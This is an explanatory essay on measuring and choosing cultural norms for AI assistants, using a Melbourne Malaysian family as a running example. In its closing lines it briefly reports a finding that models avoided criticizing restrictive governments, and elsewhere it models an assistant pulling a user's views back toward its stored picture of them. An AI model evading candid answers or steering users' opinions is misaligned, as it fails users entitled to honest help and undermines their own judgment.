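To test steering, the researchers told the models to answer the 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions as people from each of 15 countries. They tried a prompt from earlier research and another that software had tuned using half of the questions and people's real answers to them. They then divided the average distance between models and people by the average distance between people of different countries. The ratios were 6.14 for the first prompt and 1.94 for the tuned one. Both are above 1, so by this measure a randomly chosen foreign country was,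 on average, a better guide to a country's answers than a steered model was.

That result is compatible with Tao and colleagues' finding that naming a country improved the fit for most countries, because a model can move closer to a country and still be further away than the country's neighbours are. The ratios may also exaggerate the failure, because national averages bunch towards the middle of a scale, while a model that has to pick one option often picks one near an end.

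Models may imitate people badly partly because producing an answer in character is harder than recognizing one, as Pandey, Saha and Choudhury (2025) point out in *To Generate or Discriminate?*. They had four models predict whether readers came from India, Mexico or the United States, based on what the readers found hard to understand in English book reviews. The models did better with real readers than with simulated ones, but lost much of this ability when they had to judge individuals. A model that imitates Malaysians badly may therefore contain more information about Malaysia than its imitation suggests, though perhaps not enough to judge a particular Malaysian accurately.

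### Doubts about the surveys

Comparing countries works only if people who hold the same view give the same answer wherever they live, a condition researchers call measurement invariance. Wightman and colleagues note that it is an open question whether surveys can compare values accurately across diverse cultures. Interviewers for the World Values Survey ask whether "greater respect for authority" would be a good thing. One person may think of the police and another of their parents, and their answers would then differ even if they agreed about both. Another question is about confidence in "churches", a word interviewers replace with a local equivalent such as "mosques" or "temples". The change makes the question sensible in Malaysia, but Malaysians and Germans are then rating different things.

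The latest completed wave of the World Values Survey used a mix of face-to-face interviews, telephone calls, web forms and paper questionnaires. People may well be franker about religion or sex on a web form than with an interviewer in their home.

The answers are also getting old. That wave ran from 2017 to 2022, and the American interviews date from 2017, according to a catalogue record of the World Values Survey (2024). *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) treats the age of the data and the representativeness of the samples as problems for the whole field. The European Social Survey is newer but covers only Europe and Israel. Neither the World Values Survey's Malaysian sample nor the European Social Survey would include the Melbourne grandmother, who left Malaysia decades ago.

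The result also depends on how the answers are compared. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) applies several methods to World Values Survey data, some based on a country's average answer and others on the full spread of answers. These methods can lead to opposite conclusions. If half of a country answers 1 and the other half answers 5, a model that answers 3 matches the average exactly, even though nobody in the country gave that answer.

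### Questions the model may already know

The questionnaires may have been in the models' training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models for signs of this, using four well-known psychological questionnaires. When the researchers blanked out the most informative word of each question, GPT-5 filled it in correctly 79% of the time, and the average model did so 39% of the time. When told to aim for a particular score, GPT-5 missed by only 0.1 points on average.

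Some of this doesn't require memory. Anyone who understands a question about being outgoing can tell which answer makes a person look outgoing, and a clever reader can guess a missing word. When the models had to reproduce whole questions from their numbers, their versions were on average no closer to the original than a short definition of the trait would be. GPT-5's 79% is harder to explain without memory.

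Han and colleagues did not test the WVS, but the 40-question Portrait Values Questionnaire was one of the two questionnaires that showed the strongest signs of contamination. The European Social Survey includes a 21-question short form of it, so some of the questions that Wightman and colleagues used in place of the WVS may be contaminated too.

Whether a model has seen a survey's results matters more than whether it has seen the questions. A model trained on published tables of Malaysian opinion can repeat them when told to answer as a Malaysian. It would score high on steering, but the firm would learn nothing about how it handles a quarrel over a boyfriend.

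### Whether a country shares one set of answers

All these comparisons treat a country as having answers for a model to match. Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists introduced in the 1980s, offers a way to check. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied it to language models. The method has three steps:

1. Correlate every person's answers with every other person's, which gives a table of agreement.
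2. Find the single pattern that explains as much of this table as possible, and calculate its share of the total variance. A large share suggests that people are drawing on one common set of answers.
3. Score each person by how closely they follow the pattern, and estimate the common answers as an average that gives more weight to people with high scores. The theory calls this score "cultural competence", although it only measures closeness to the majority.

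If four people's answers all correlate at 0.6 with one another, the main pattern explains 70% of the variance and each of the other three explains 10%, so there is one consensus. If the four instead form two pairs, with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair and none between them, two patterns explain 47.5% each. The group then has two sets of answers, and its average describes neither pair. A household in which the grandmother and mother agree about food, and the two grandchildren agree about something else, would look like this.

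Pothugunta and Lalor used WVS data from ten countries. Five have little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, the Netherlands, Greece and Germany) and five have more (the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru). They told ten models to answer for each country, using six prompts, and treated the resulting 60 sets of answers for each country as a second population. Then they compared how often the two populations' common answers were the same, and which population's members agreed more with each other.

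In the more diverse countries, the models' common answers matched the people's on every question about religion, but the models' answers agreed with one another more than the people's did. The main pattern explained about 17 percentage points more of the variance among models than among people. The models' answers also agreed more with one another on science and technology, but their common answers matched the people's on only 36% of questions in the more diverse countries and 48% in the less diverse ones. On well-being, people's answers in the less diverse countries agreed much more than the models' did. Some of those questions are about how often a family has gone without food or medicine, so they measure experience rather than norms.

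The extra agreement among models should be treated with some caution, because 60 sets of answers from ten models are not equivalent to answers from 60 people, and five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family. Pothugunta and Lalor also focus on how models differ from people and don't say whether each country has a consensus. Anyone with the survey data can check this, and should do so before trying to match "Malaysian values" on a topic. If Malaysians fall into two or three groups with different answers about religion in public life, a higher score for matching their average is not a useful goal.

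### From stated values to chosen actions

Even a sound survey score measures only how a model answers a survey, and families mostly ask assistants for other things. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared models' stated values with the actions they chose. For each combination of 12 countries, 11 topics and 56 values, a model first rated its agreement with the value, then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it.

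GPT-4o-mini's statement and choice conflicted in 1,144 of 7,392 combinations, or about 15%. The researchers' main measure of consistency gives a worse result, 0.56 out of 1, because it leaves out the many cases in which the model supported a value both times. On that measure, most of the models were less consistent for African and Asian countries than for Western ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.46 for the United States and 0.31 for the Philippines. A survey may therefore be a worse guide to behaviour in the places where developers most need one. However, the "actions" were written options on a list, so the study compared answers to one questionnaire with answers to another.

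*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) asks 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 real requests for advice on Reddit. Each option expresses a different value. Ten models from different countries and companies chose values in almost identical proportions. This supports the earlier finding that models from different places have similar leanings, though Reddit posts are a narrow sample of the problems people face worldwide.

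### Advice on personal dilemmas

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage, a degree chosen by the user's parents and a job abroad that would mean leaving them. The prompts came in seven languages, with and without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted from these ratings a score for the user's country, derived from the World Values Survey.

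The headline result is that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values, with the largest gap for Nigeria (1.85). Japan was the only country for which it was less individualist (by 0.43), which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes. These figures depend on the survey questions behind the country scores, and most of those seem to be the wrong ones. The audit's labels don't match the wording in the World Values Survey's questionnaire:

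| Question | What the audit takes it to measure | What the questionnaire asks about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q71 | Deference to authority | Confidence in the government |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Q45 | Attitudes to divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in one's life |

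Only the last label fits, and it covers two of the ten dilemmas. The audit appears to have compared advice about leaving an unhappy marriage with opinions about respect for authority. Neither the size of the gap nor the Japanese exception is reliable enough to use.

The ratings of the advice do not depend on those questions. When the prompt was in the user's own language and named no country, the average rating was above the midpoint of 3 for every country, from 3.15 for India to 4.17 for Nigeria. Adding "I am from" and the country lowered the average from 4.05 to 3.52 for Mexico and from 3.95 to 3.50 for China, barely changed it for Russia or Germany, and raised it slightly for Brazil. The models evidently adjust their advice to a stated nationality, but unevenly across countries.

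It is less clear whether ratings above 3 show a Western lean. Only two models rated the replies, and they agreed only moderately and had access to the user's country. The dilemmas also come from people who already lean towards one choice. The student hates the degree "deeply", and the newly married woman does not want to give up her career. An assistant that sides with the person asking would look individualist in any country. A fairer test would also present the same dilemmas from the parents' point of view. For example, the Melbourne father could ask how to persuade his daughter to stay at home, to see whether the assistant still favours her independence.

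### Writing with an assistant's suggestions

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. Randomly selected participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept with one key. The researchers did not tell GPT-4o to favour any culture.

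The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Participants ignored most suggestions, yet about half of the text in the Indians' essays came from the model, compared with 42% in the Americans'. With suggestions, Indian and American essays were more alike, and their average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 means identical. Most of the change seems to have been in the Indian essays. Suggestions moved them towards what Americans wrote unaided (an effect size of 0.22) more than they moved American essays towards what Indians wrote unaided (0.12), though both effects are small.

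The researchers also trained a simple program to tell which country a writer came from. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% without suggestions to 83.5% with them. For the emails alone it fell from 82.9% to 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Emails about leave don't discuss topics like pizza or Christmas, so the suggestions must have changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain this, since errors fell by similar amounts in both groups. In the essays about Diwali, details such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi gave way to family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth".

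This is the most direct evidence that a model's lean affects its users, because it compares random groups of people doing an ordinary task. But the study is small, with only 24 Indians writing without suggestions. All the participants came from one English-language recruitment site, and the model dates from 2024. Three Indians chose sushi as their favourite food with suggestions and none did without them, which could easily be chance. The email result matters more for an assistant. If the Melbourne father asks for leave at the end of Ramadan, accepting a few suggestions could make his letter read like one any of his colleagues might have sent. He might like that in a letter to his Australian employer but not in one to his uncle.

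Agarwal and colleagues tested only one model, so they could not show whether models with more Western survey scores make people's writing more Western. The other studies didn't test that either. The speaker firm can treat a survey score as a reason to look for a problem in its product, but it can't yet use the score to predict how large the problem will be.

### A checklist for a survey score

1. Ask the questions again with the options reversed, the instructions reworded and a neutral option added. Disregard any difference between models that is smaller than the changes this produces.
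2. Count refusals separately. Nguyen and Ahmad found that rewording a question about God to avoid one model's refusals made that question look like the least reliable of the ten.
3. Look up the exact wording of the survey questions, and when and how people answered them.
4. Check that the questions cover the product's own topics. A family assistant needs evidence about food, money and parents more than about confidence in parliament.
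5. Test for a consensus among the people surveyed before trying to match their average.
6. If a prompt names a country, compare the result with a neighbouring country's real answers as well as with the unprompted model.
7. Try the model on real requests, in the users' languages, and have people from the communities concerned judge the replies without knowing which model or prompt produced them.

The Western lean passes most of these checks. Researchers have found it with different questionnaires, measures and models, and Nguyen and Ahmad found it again after measuring the noise. The lean is less certain outside English, and its size in everyday help is unknown. The finding that people within a country differ widely is also secure, since it comes mainly from people's own answers. Claims about a model's exact place on a cultural map fail the checks, as do claims that one model narrowly leads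 another. The checks support cultural prompting only as a technique that often helps and needs testing in each country. The speaker firm should therefore ignore a small difference in the two models' scores for Malaysia and focus on the seventh check.

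## Deciding whose norms have a claim

Suppose the speaker firm found a model whose answers matched Malaysians' answers on every question and in every format. The firm would then know what Malaysians think, but it still wouldn't know whether the speaker in the Melbourne kitchen should act on those views.

### From opinion to obligation

The philosopher Iason Gabriel traces this problem to the distinction between facts and values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argues that nobody can work out what ought to be done just by studying what people do or believe, because people can be mistaken. If a survey found that most Malaysians think a daughter should live with her parents until she marries, it wouldn't follow that the assistant should advise the nineteen-year-old to stay at home. That conclusion needs another premise, such as "an assistant should advise people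 according to the majority view in the country their family came from". No survey can establish this premise, because it is a claim about authority. Even if most Malaysians agreed with it, we would still need a reason why their agreement settles the matter for her.

People's preferences are also an unreliable guide to what an assistant should do. Gabriel gives three reasons. People sometimes want things that harm them. They have preferences about how other people behave, including in private. And they adapt what they want to their circumstances, so someone who has had few opportunities may ask for little.

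Opinions change too, and an assistant that follows them can slow the change down. In the mathematical model built by Tomašev and colleagues, $V$ stands for a user's values and $M$ for the assistant's picture of them. At each step the picture moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the user, while the assistant's influence pulls the user a fraction $\alpha$ of the way back towards the picture:

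$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda (V_t - M_t), \qquad V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha (M_t - V_t)$$

The full model also includes friends, experience and chance, which this example leaves out. Suppose the mother's view $V$ on some subject has just moved from 0 to 1, while the assistant's picture of it, $M$, is still at 0. Because $\lambda V + \alpha M$ stays constant, the two meet at $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, they meet at one third, so she loses two thirds of her change of mind. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured $\alpha$ in a real family, but the example shows how an assistant could hold its user back while matching her past opinions faithfully.

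Facts about people's opinions still matter once someone has decided how to use them. If the father wants to be polite to his uncle, the uncle's expectations largely determine how he should act, but it was the father who decided to be polite. The missing premise is about whose decisions count. The candidates are the user, the local majority, the household or religious community, the developer, and a set of principles that people of different outlooks could all accept.

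### The user

1. Adults are entitled to decide how to live their own lives.
2. An assistant that steers people by somebody else's norms, without being asked, interferes with those decisions.
3. So an assistant should follow the norms of the person using it.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) defends a version of this that leaves room for guidance. It separates "consented guidance", in which people authorize a system to hold them to their own longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. If the father tells his phone to talk him out of lunch during Ramadan, he has consented to that guidance, but the same words would be an imposition if he had never asked for them.

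But the conclusion covers more than the first premise does. Many requests concern other people's lives, as when the father wants to search his daughter's calendar. Gabriel warns that if preferences about other people's conduct count automatically, they can restrict those people's freedom. A defender can reply by narrowing the conclusion to the user's own life. Gabriel cites one way to do this, John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which says that people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else. The narrower conclusion gives the daughter authority over what she drinks and reads, and gives the father none over her calendar. It doesn't settle which matters belong to a person's own life. The grandmother might well say that whom her granddaughter marries is the family's business.

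### The local majority

One argument for the majority rests on legitimacy, meaning a rule-maker's right to be obeyed:

1. People who share a place need some rules in common.
2. The fairest way to choose them is to give everyone an equal say, which usually means that the majority decides.
3. So an assistant should follow the majority's norms in the place where it is used.

Gabriel lists several points in favour of voting. It treats people as equals, lets more of them live under rules they chose, and can make principles binding in a way that a good argument alone cannot. Answering a survey is different from voting, because someone who tells an interviewer that religion is very important in life has not authorized a rule for the neighbours. The argument therefore supports following laws that people had a real say in making, and gives much less support to following majority opinion.

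A second argument concerns newcomers:

1. A society's norms make life easier for everyone in it, including people who have just arrived.
2. People who benefit from others' restraint owe them the same restraint.
3. So newcomers, and the assistants they use, should follow local norms.

This works well for queueing or keeping the noise down at night, but it does little for norms that nobody else depends on. The family takes no advantage of its neighbours by eating halal food or speaking Malay at the table. It is also unclear which majority counts as local, since the family's suburb, Melbourne and Australia may all have different ones. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds that an answer most people accept may systematically fail a minority, and that an average score will hide the failure.

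The majority's norms have a stronger claim in dealings between strangers. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) points out that strangers have only general norms to go by, whereas friends and relatives can rely on their history with each other. Two friends, for example, may take turns paying for dinner based on who paid last time. When the father writes to a landlord he has never met, the letter should follow Australian custom, but that custom has little bearing on how he teases his sister.

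Gabriel also considers tying an assistant to a society's own principles of justice, where those have wide support, but finds that this approach has limits. Some societies support oppressive practices. Societies with decent principles can still clash with one another. And AI may operate across borders, as the father's messages to Kuala Lumpur do.

### The household or religious community

1. Some good things, such as a halal kitchen or a shared day of rest, exist only where a group can keep its own rules.
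2. The members know those rules and live with the results, while a distant company does neither.
3. So a group should set the norms for its shared life, including those of any assistant it shares.

Leibo and colleagues favour something close to this. They want many assistants that communities can customize, so that one for comedy writing can swear even though one for a kindergarten can't. They think a single standard for everyone tends to make assistants behave like corporate customer-service representatives.

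But a household cannot type an instruction. Somebody speaks for it, often whoever set up the account, and a member whom its rules harm may have no way to leave. Voting doesn't fully solve this, even among people who wish each other well. Suppose someone asks the kitchen speaker for a recipe that contains wine, and three members of the family rank what it should do:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
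| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grandmother | Decline | Replace the wine with stock | Read it as written |
| Father | Replace the wine with stock | Read it as written | Decline |
| Daughter | Read it as written | Decline | Replace the wine with stock |

The daughter would rather look the recipe up herself than get an altered one. Two of the three prefer declining to replacing, two prefer replacing to reading, and two prefer reading to declining. Whatever the speaker does, a majority would prefer something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in the eighteenth century. Gabriel cites later theorems, beginning with Kenneth Arrow's, which prove that every rule for combining people's rankings violates some condition that looks mild.

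Real families rarely vote on recipes, and the grandmother probably gets her way in the kitchen because everyone is used to it. That is a fair reply about the kitchen, but not about the daughter's phone, which isn't part of the shared life that the first premise protects.

The case is harder when a group's norms affect outsiders. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, discuss a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They think a society often has to manage claims like the baker's rather than simply reject them. But the argument from self-government can't justify the refusal by itself, because the couple never belonged to the group whose rule the baker is following.

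### The developer

1. A company should answer for the harm its product does.
2. Nobody can fairly answer for conduct that other people control.
3. So the developer should have the final say over its assistant's norms.

Developers already have a great deal of control over what an assistant treats as appropriate, which Leibo and colleagues describe as a deliberate design choice. A company picks the training data, hires the raters and writes their instructions, and it can ask raters to apply its rubric as jurors apply the law, instead of voting for what they like. It also has more reason to be strict than a social media platform does, because people may take the assistant's words as the company's own.

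However, a company's responsibility for harm gives it authority only over what might cause harm. The maker of a pressure cooker is responsible if it explodes, but this gives the maker no say in what a family cooks. Companies also answer mainly to courts, regulators and paying customers, so the grandmother, who didn't buy the speaker, has little influence over the firm that largely shaped its manners. OpenAI itself disclaims the authority to choose values for everyone. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) opens by saying that no one person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone, and a later OpenAI post on training models towards beneficial traits leaves the choice of values to "societal deliberation and collective input".

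A developer can reply that somebody has to choose, since every model has some tendencies, and that people can at least challenge a published choice. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a public reference point that people can use to understand and criticize the company's decisions. This is an advantage over secret rules, but people who criticize the Spec have no power to change it.

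### Principles people could all accept

Gabriel's own proposal adapts the work of the American political philosopher John Rawls, who asked how people with different religions and moralities could live under one set of political institutions:

1. People will go on disagreeing about how to live, even when they are reasonable and well informed.
2. An assistant built on one moral doctrine would therefore impose it on people who reasonably reject it, even if the doctrine were true.
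3. People can agree on principles for a limited subject while disagreeing about the reasons for them.
4. So AI should follow principles that people with different outlooks can each accept for their own reasons.

Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. In the Melbourne family, the grandmother might think that reading another person's messages is a sin, the mother that it is bad manners, and the daughter that it violates her rights. Each can accept, for her own reasons, a speaker that keeps messages private. Gabriel's best candidate for a worldwide consensus is the doctrine of human rights.

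When people can't find principles they already share, Gabriel suggests asking what they would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be or what they will believe. If a family set up the speaker before learning which member each of them would be, nobody would let parents search everyone's calendar, because they might turn out to be the daughter. They wouldn't want jokes about prayer either, because they might be the grandmother. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to insist on safety and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, Gabriel thinks they would want humans to keep some control and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

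Principles that everyone accepts may be too vague to use. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of guidelines for AI, which converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The guidelines differed on what these words meant and whom they applied to. Companies and other private bodies had written the largest share, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus on AI may be premature. A real consensus would have to give concrete guidance, and people would have to still endorse its principles after seeing them in practice.

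Shared principles such as fairness can govern how an assistant treats people whose norms conflict. They don't determine what the assistant should cook for the grandmother's birthday, but the proposal doesn't need them to, because the people who will eat the meal can choose the menu.

### Living together without agreement

Leibo and colleagues doubt that anyone should look for shared moral principles. They start from the question "how can we live together?" and the observation that people already do so without agreeing. They define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent, and a sanction as any expression of approval or disapproval, from a raised eyebrow to a fine. Behaviour becomes a norm when a population, by convention, approves of it or disapproves of the alternative. This definition depends on how people react, whereas Bicchieri's depends on what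 they expect of one another. Because precedent can establish almost any convention, norms may be arbitrary, inefficient or unfair.

The philosopher Michael Walzer distinguished "thick" morality, full of one culture's particular rules, from a "thin" morality that cultures might share. Leibo and colleagues argue that people learn their culture's morality whole, and they reject the idea that thin morality is a foundation on which each culture builds. They add that breaking an arbitrary rule can feel just as bad as breaking an important one. The mother in Melbourne, for example, may be as upset by shoes in the house as by a lie. As a result, they argue, people can't easily tell which of their own rules others share.

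On this view, a society holds together through its ways of handling conflict, such as courts, legislatures and the habit of not discussing politics at dinner. Any decision about a shared AI system creates winners and losers, and designers should care about keeping the losers involved as well as pleasing enough people. In a 2025 paper, Leibo and colleagues want to drop what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would end up agreeing. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Having dropped the assumption, they recommend that AI systems respond to context, let communities customize them, keep adapting, and answer to many centres of authority instead of one.

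Leibo and colleagues disagree with Gabriel less than they appear to. They mainly criticize the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had developed further in one another's company. Gabriel doesn't rely on that idea either, and an overlapping consensus lets people keep their different values. The main disagreement is over what people must share for an arrangement to work. Gabriel thinks they must share principles that they endorse. Leibo and colleagues think it can be enough that people regard a procedure as legitimate, as when the loser of a court case accepts the ruling. They add that self-interest, habit and coercion can also keep a society stable.

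Stability of that sort doesn't make an arrangement fair, though. The fifteen-year-old's household is stable, but he eats what his family gives him because he has no money to buy anything else. Concluding that the assistant should therefore support the arrangement would again derive an obligation from a fact. Leibo and colleagues concede that "appropriate" does not mean "morally good", and give slavery as an example of a practice that people once considered appropriate. If legitimacy is what matters instead, people need to agree at least on fair procedures, which is already a modest overlapping consensus. The two approaches fit together best if the shared principles are few and mostly about procedure. The theory of appropriateness then explains why nearly everything else should vary from place to place.

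### Asking people directly

Both the majority's claim and the search for a consensus depend on what people would accept, and several teams have tried to find out by asking them.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 English-speaking participants from many countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. Participants described their background and what they wanted from a model, then rated models' answers, many of them on subjects that divide cultures, without guidelines on what makes an answer good. The dataset links each rating to the participant's profile, so anyone using it can see who preferred what. It was made as a resource for other researchers, and no developer committed to acting on it.

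Ratings can record a preference only if raters see an answer that fits it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if the model writes only secular replies, the data will never show that anyone wanted a religious one. Even though the answers in the PRISM dataset came from 21 models, standard training methods failed to learn a preference for traditional values from them.

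To see how much models leave out, Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests in their own language and chose among four replies to each. For most requests, the researchers prepared one reply at each end of an axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map and one in between, and used a model's ordinary answer as the fourth. People's choices centred on the balanced replies but varied widely in every country. When the researchers had 21 models answer freely in English, almost all fell on the secular, self-expressive side of the map.

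Their headline result is that the models' answers matched the preferences of 41% of people. They took the lowest model score on each axis and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% therefore preferred replies that were more traditional or more concerned with security than any model's. Some of the spread among people must be due to chance, because each person's position is based on about 14 choices across the two axes. Chance can't explain why people's preferences centred on balanced replies and the models' answers didn't.

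As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four replies at once "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one reply favouring security rose from 30% to 53%. They then used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons, which they published as a dataset called Community Alignment. The dataset gives developers better evidence about what people like, but developers must still decide whether to act on those preferences.

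For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers gathered views from members of the public through Polis, an online deliberation platform, turned them into a written constitution, and trained a language model to follow it.

*Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies that OpenAI ran with about 1,000 people, and in August 2025 OpenAI published a fuller exercise. Its participants were about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could all read English, a third of them living in the United States. They ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 requests and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers by its interpretation of the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is an imperfect measure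 of agreement with the Spec, because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some for the next version of the Spec, deferred others, and rejected some for reasons of principle or feasibility. Its staff made those decisions, and it did not check the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI also says that rules with higher authority in the Spec are less likely to change, so the public had the least influence over the rules that matter most. It acknowledges that such a process, with many automated steps, may not confer enough legitimacy.

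A 2026 successor, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues), looked at the reasons behind the rankings. It contains about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 requests, drawn from the same group of participants. The criteria often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user wanted it, another was to include relevant Islamic context, and another was to mention the drawbacks for women. Hitzig and colleagues also made a short version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per request. For the Senegal question, it kept the neutral tone and a mention of gender equality but dropped the Islamic context. They acknowledge that the short version often favours the dominant views among participants.

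Small choices about how to count ratings also matter. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average that only its author rated. Participants didn't see each other's written criteria, so a point that only one person thought to make gets less weight, although its author may rate it highly enough to offset some of that.

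Hitzig and colleagues then tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. A given person preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time. Because the method predicts a group's preferences noticeably better than an individual's, it would be more useful to a developer choosing one set of rules for everybody than to the grandmother.

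### Matching norms to candidates

None of the candidates has a good claim to everything, but each has a good claim to something.

| Kind of norm | Best claim | Why | In the household |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How people live their own lives | The user | The consequences fall mainly on them | What the daughter drinks at a party |
| Conventions and manners among strangers | The local majority | They work only if people do what others expect | How the father addresses a new landlord |
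| Law | The local majority, where people have a real say in making it | A fair procedure chose the rule and can change it | Whether everyone wears a seat belt |
| Rules for shared rooms, meals and worship | The household or religious community | Its members know the rules and live with them | What the kitchen speaker suggests for dinner |
| Safety of the product | The developer | It answers for the harm | Whether the speaker explains how to mix dangerous cleaning products |
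| How to treat people whose norms conflict | Principles all of them could accept | Otherwise one side would judge its own case | Whether the speaker reads out someone's private messages |

A single request can involve several people's norms. When a daughter asks the assistant on her phone whether to introduce her boyfriend to the family, the decision is hers, so the advice should start from what she wants. The household decides how he should greet her grandmother, and the assistant should tell her what it knows of that custom even if she finds it old-fashioned. She may want to plan around her grandmother's disapproval of dating, but it gives the assistant no reason to argue her out of the visit. If she asks the kitchen speaker instead, the assistant also has to consider who else is in the room.

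## Finding out which norms apply to a user

Each member of the Melbourne family has a claim over some of what the assistant does. To respect those claims, the assistant must know who is asking and which norms that person follows, but usually nobody has told it. When somebody asks the kitchen speaker for a noodle recipe in Malay at six in the evening, the assistant has to infer both from whatever signals it has.

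A signal such as the user's language may be poor evidence of their norms, since plenty of people who speak Malay don't keep halal. Even when a signal is good evidence, the model may respond to it badly, for example by relying on a stereotype. Researchers have mostly studied how models respond, because they can measure that without knowing anything about real users.

### What users say about themselves

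A user's direct statement is usually the best evidence an assistant will get, because it comes from the person it concerns. It helps most when it gives the rule itself. If a user says "No pork or alcohol," the assistant knows what to leave out of a noodle recipe. If the user says only "I'm Muslim," the assistant has to guess which dietary rules they follow, and if they say only "I'm Malaysian," it has to guess their religion as well.

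*NormAd* (2024), an early benchmark, tested whether models could judge if somebody's behaviour was acceptable in short stories set in 75 countries. A model received either no background, the country, the country and a general value, or a rule of thumb that spelled out the norm. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the largest Llama 2 model scored 0.47 with no background, 0.17 with the country, 0.45 with the country and value, and 0.62 with the rule. Most of the other models also did best with the rule, though GPT-3.5 did better with the country and value. These models are long out of date, and a current model may well judge these stories correctly without having the norms spelled out. But however much a model has learned about a country, the country's name doesn't reveal which of its norms a particular user follows.

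Stating an identity can also affect answers that have nothing to do with it. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with six kinds of cue to a user's age, gender or ethnicity, including names, plain statements and earlier conversations. The questions covered topics such as health, law and salaries, and the user's group should have made no difference to many of the answers. Plain statements produced larger differences between groups than subtler cues did. Someone who mentions her religion to get a suitable recipe doesn't want it to change the salary the assistant tells her to ask for.

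Users who state their norms decide how much privacy to give up, at least until the assistant stores what they said. On a shared speaker, they also tell everyone in the room, so if the grandson says he eats pork while his grandmother is in the kitchen, she hears it too. People also state norms on behalf of others. When the father says "we keep halal", this is true of the kitchen but not of his son.

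### The deployer's instructions and the user's location

The deployer's instructions describe the product, such as a recipe app for halal cooking or a homework helper for a Catholic school. Using them doesn't intrude on the user's privacy as long as they don't describe a particular customer, and at the start of a conversation they may be the only evidence the assistant has about which norms apply. But the deployer wrote them with a typical customer in mind, and the actual user may be different, such as a Hindu pupil at the Catholic school.

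Some deployers add a profile of the user. Weeber and colleagues cite an experiment by Neumann and colleagues, who found more bias when a description of the user was in the system prompt, where deployers write their instructions, than when it was in the user's own message. Users usually can't see the system prompt, so they can't correct a mistake in it.

A user's location determines the prayer times and the emergency number, and usually which law applies. It is also good evidence about manners among strangers, where the local majority's norms have the best claim. It is weak evidence about a person's values, because people within a country differ so much, and for migrants it can point to the wrong country. Being in a free country also does not guarantee candid answers. Tang (2026) reports in *Meta Oversight Board study* that models queried from Australia still tended to avoid criticizing restrictive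 governments elsewhere.

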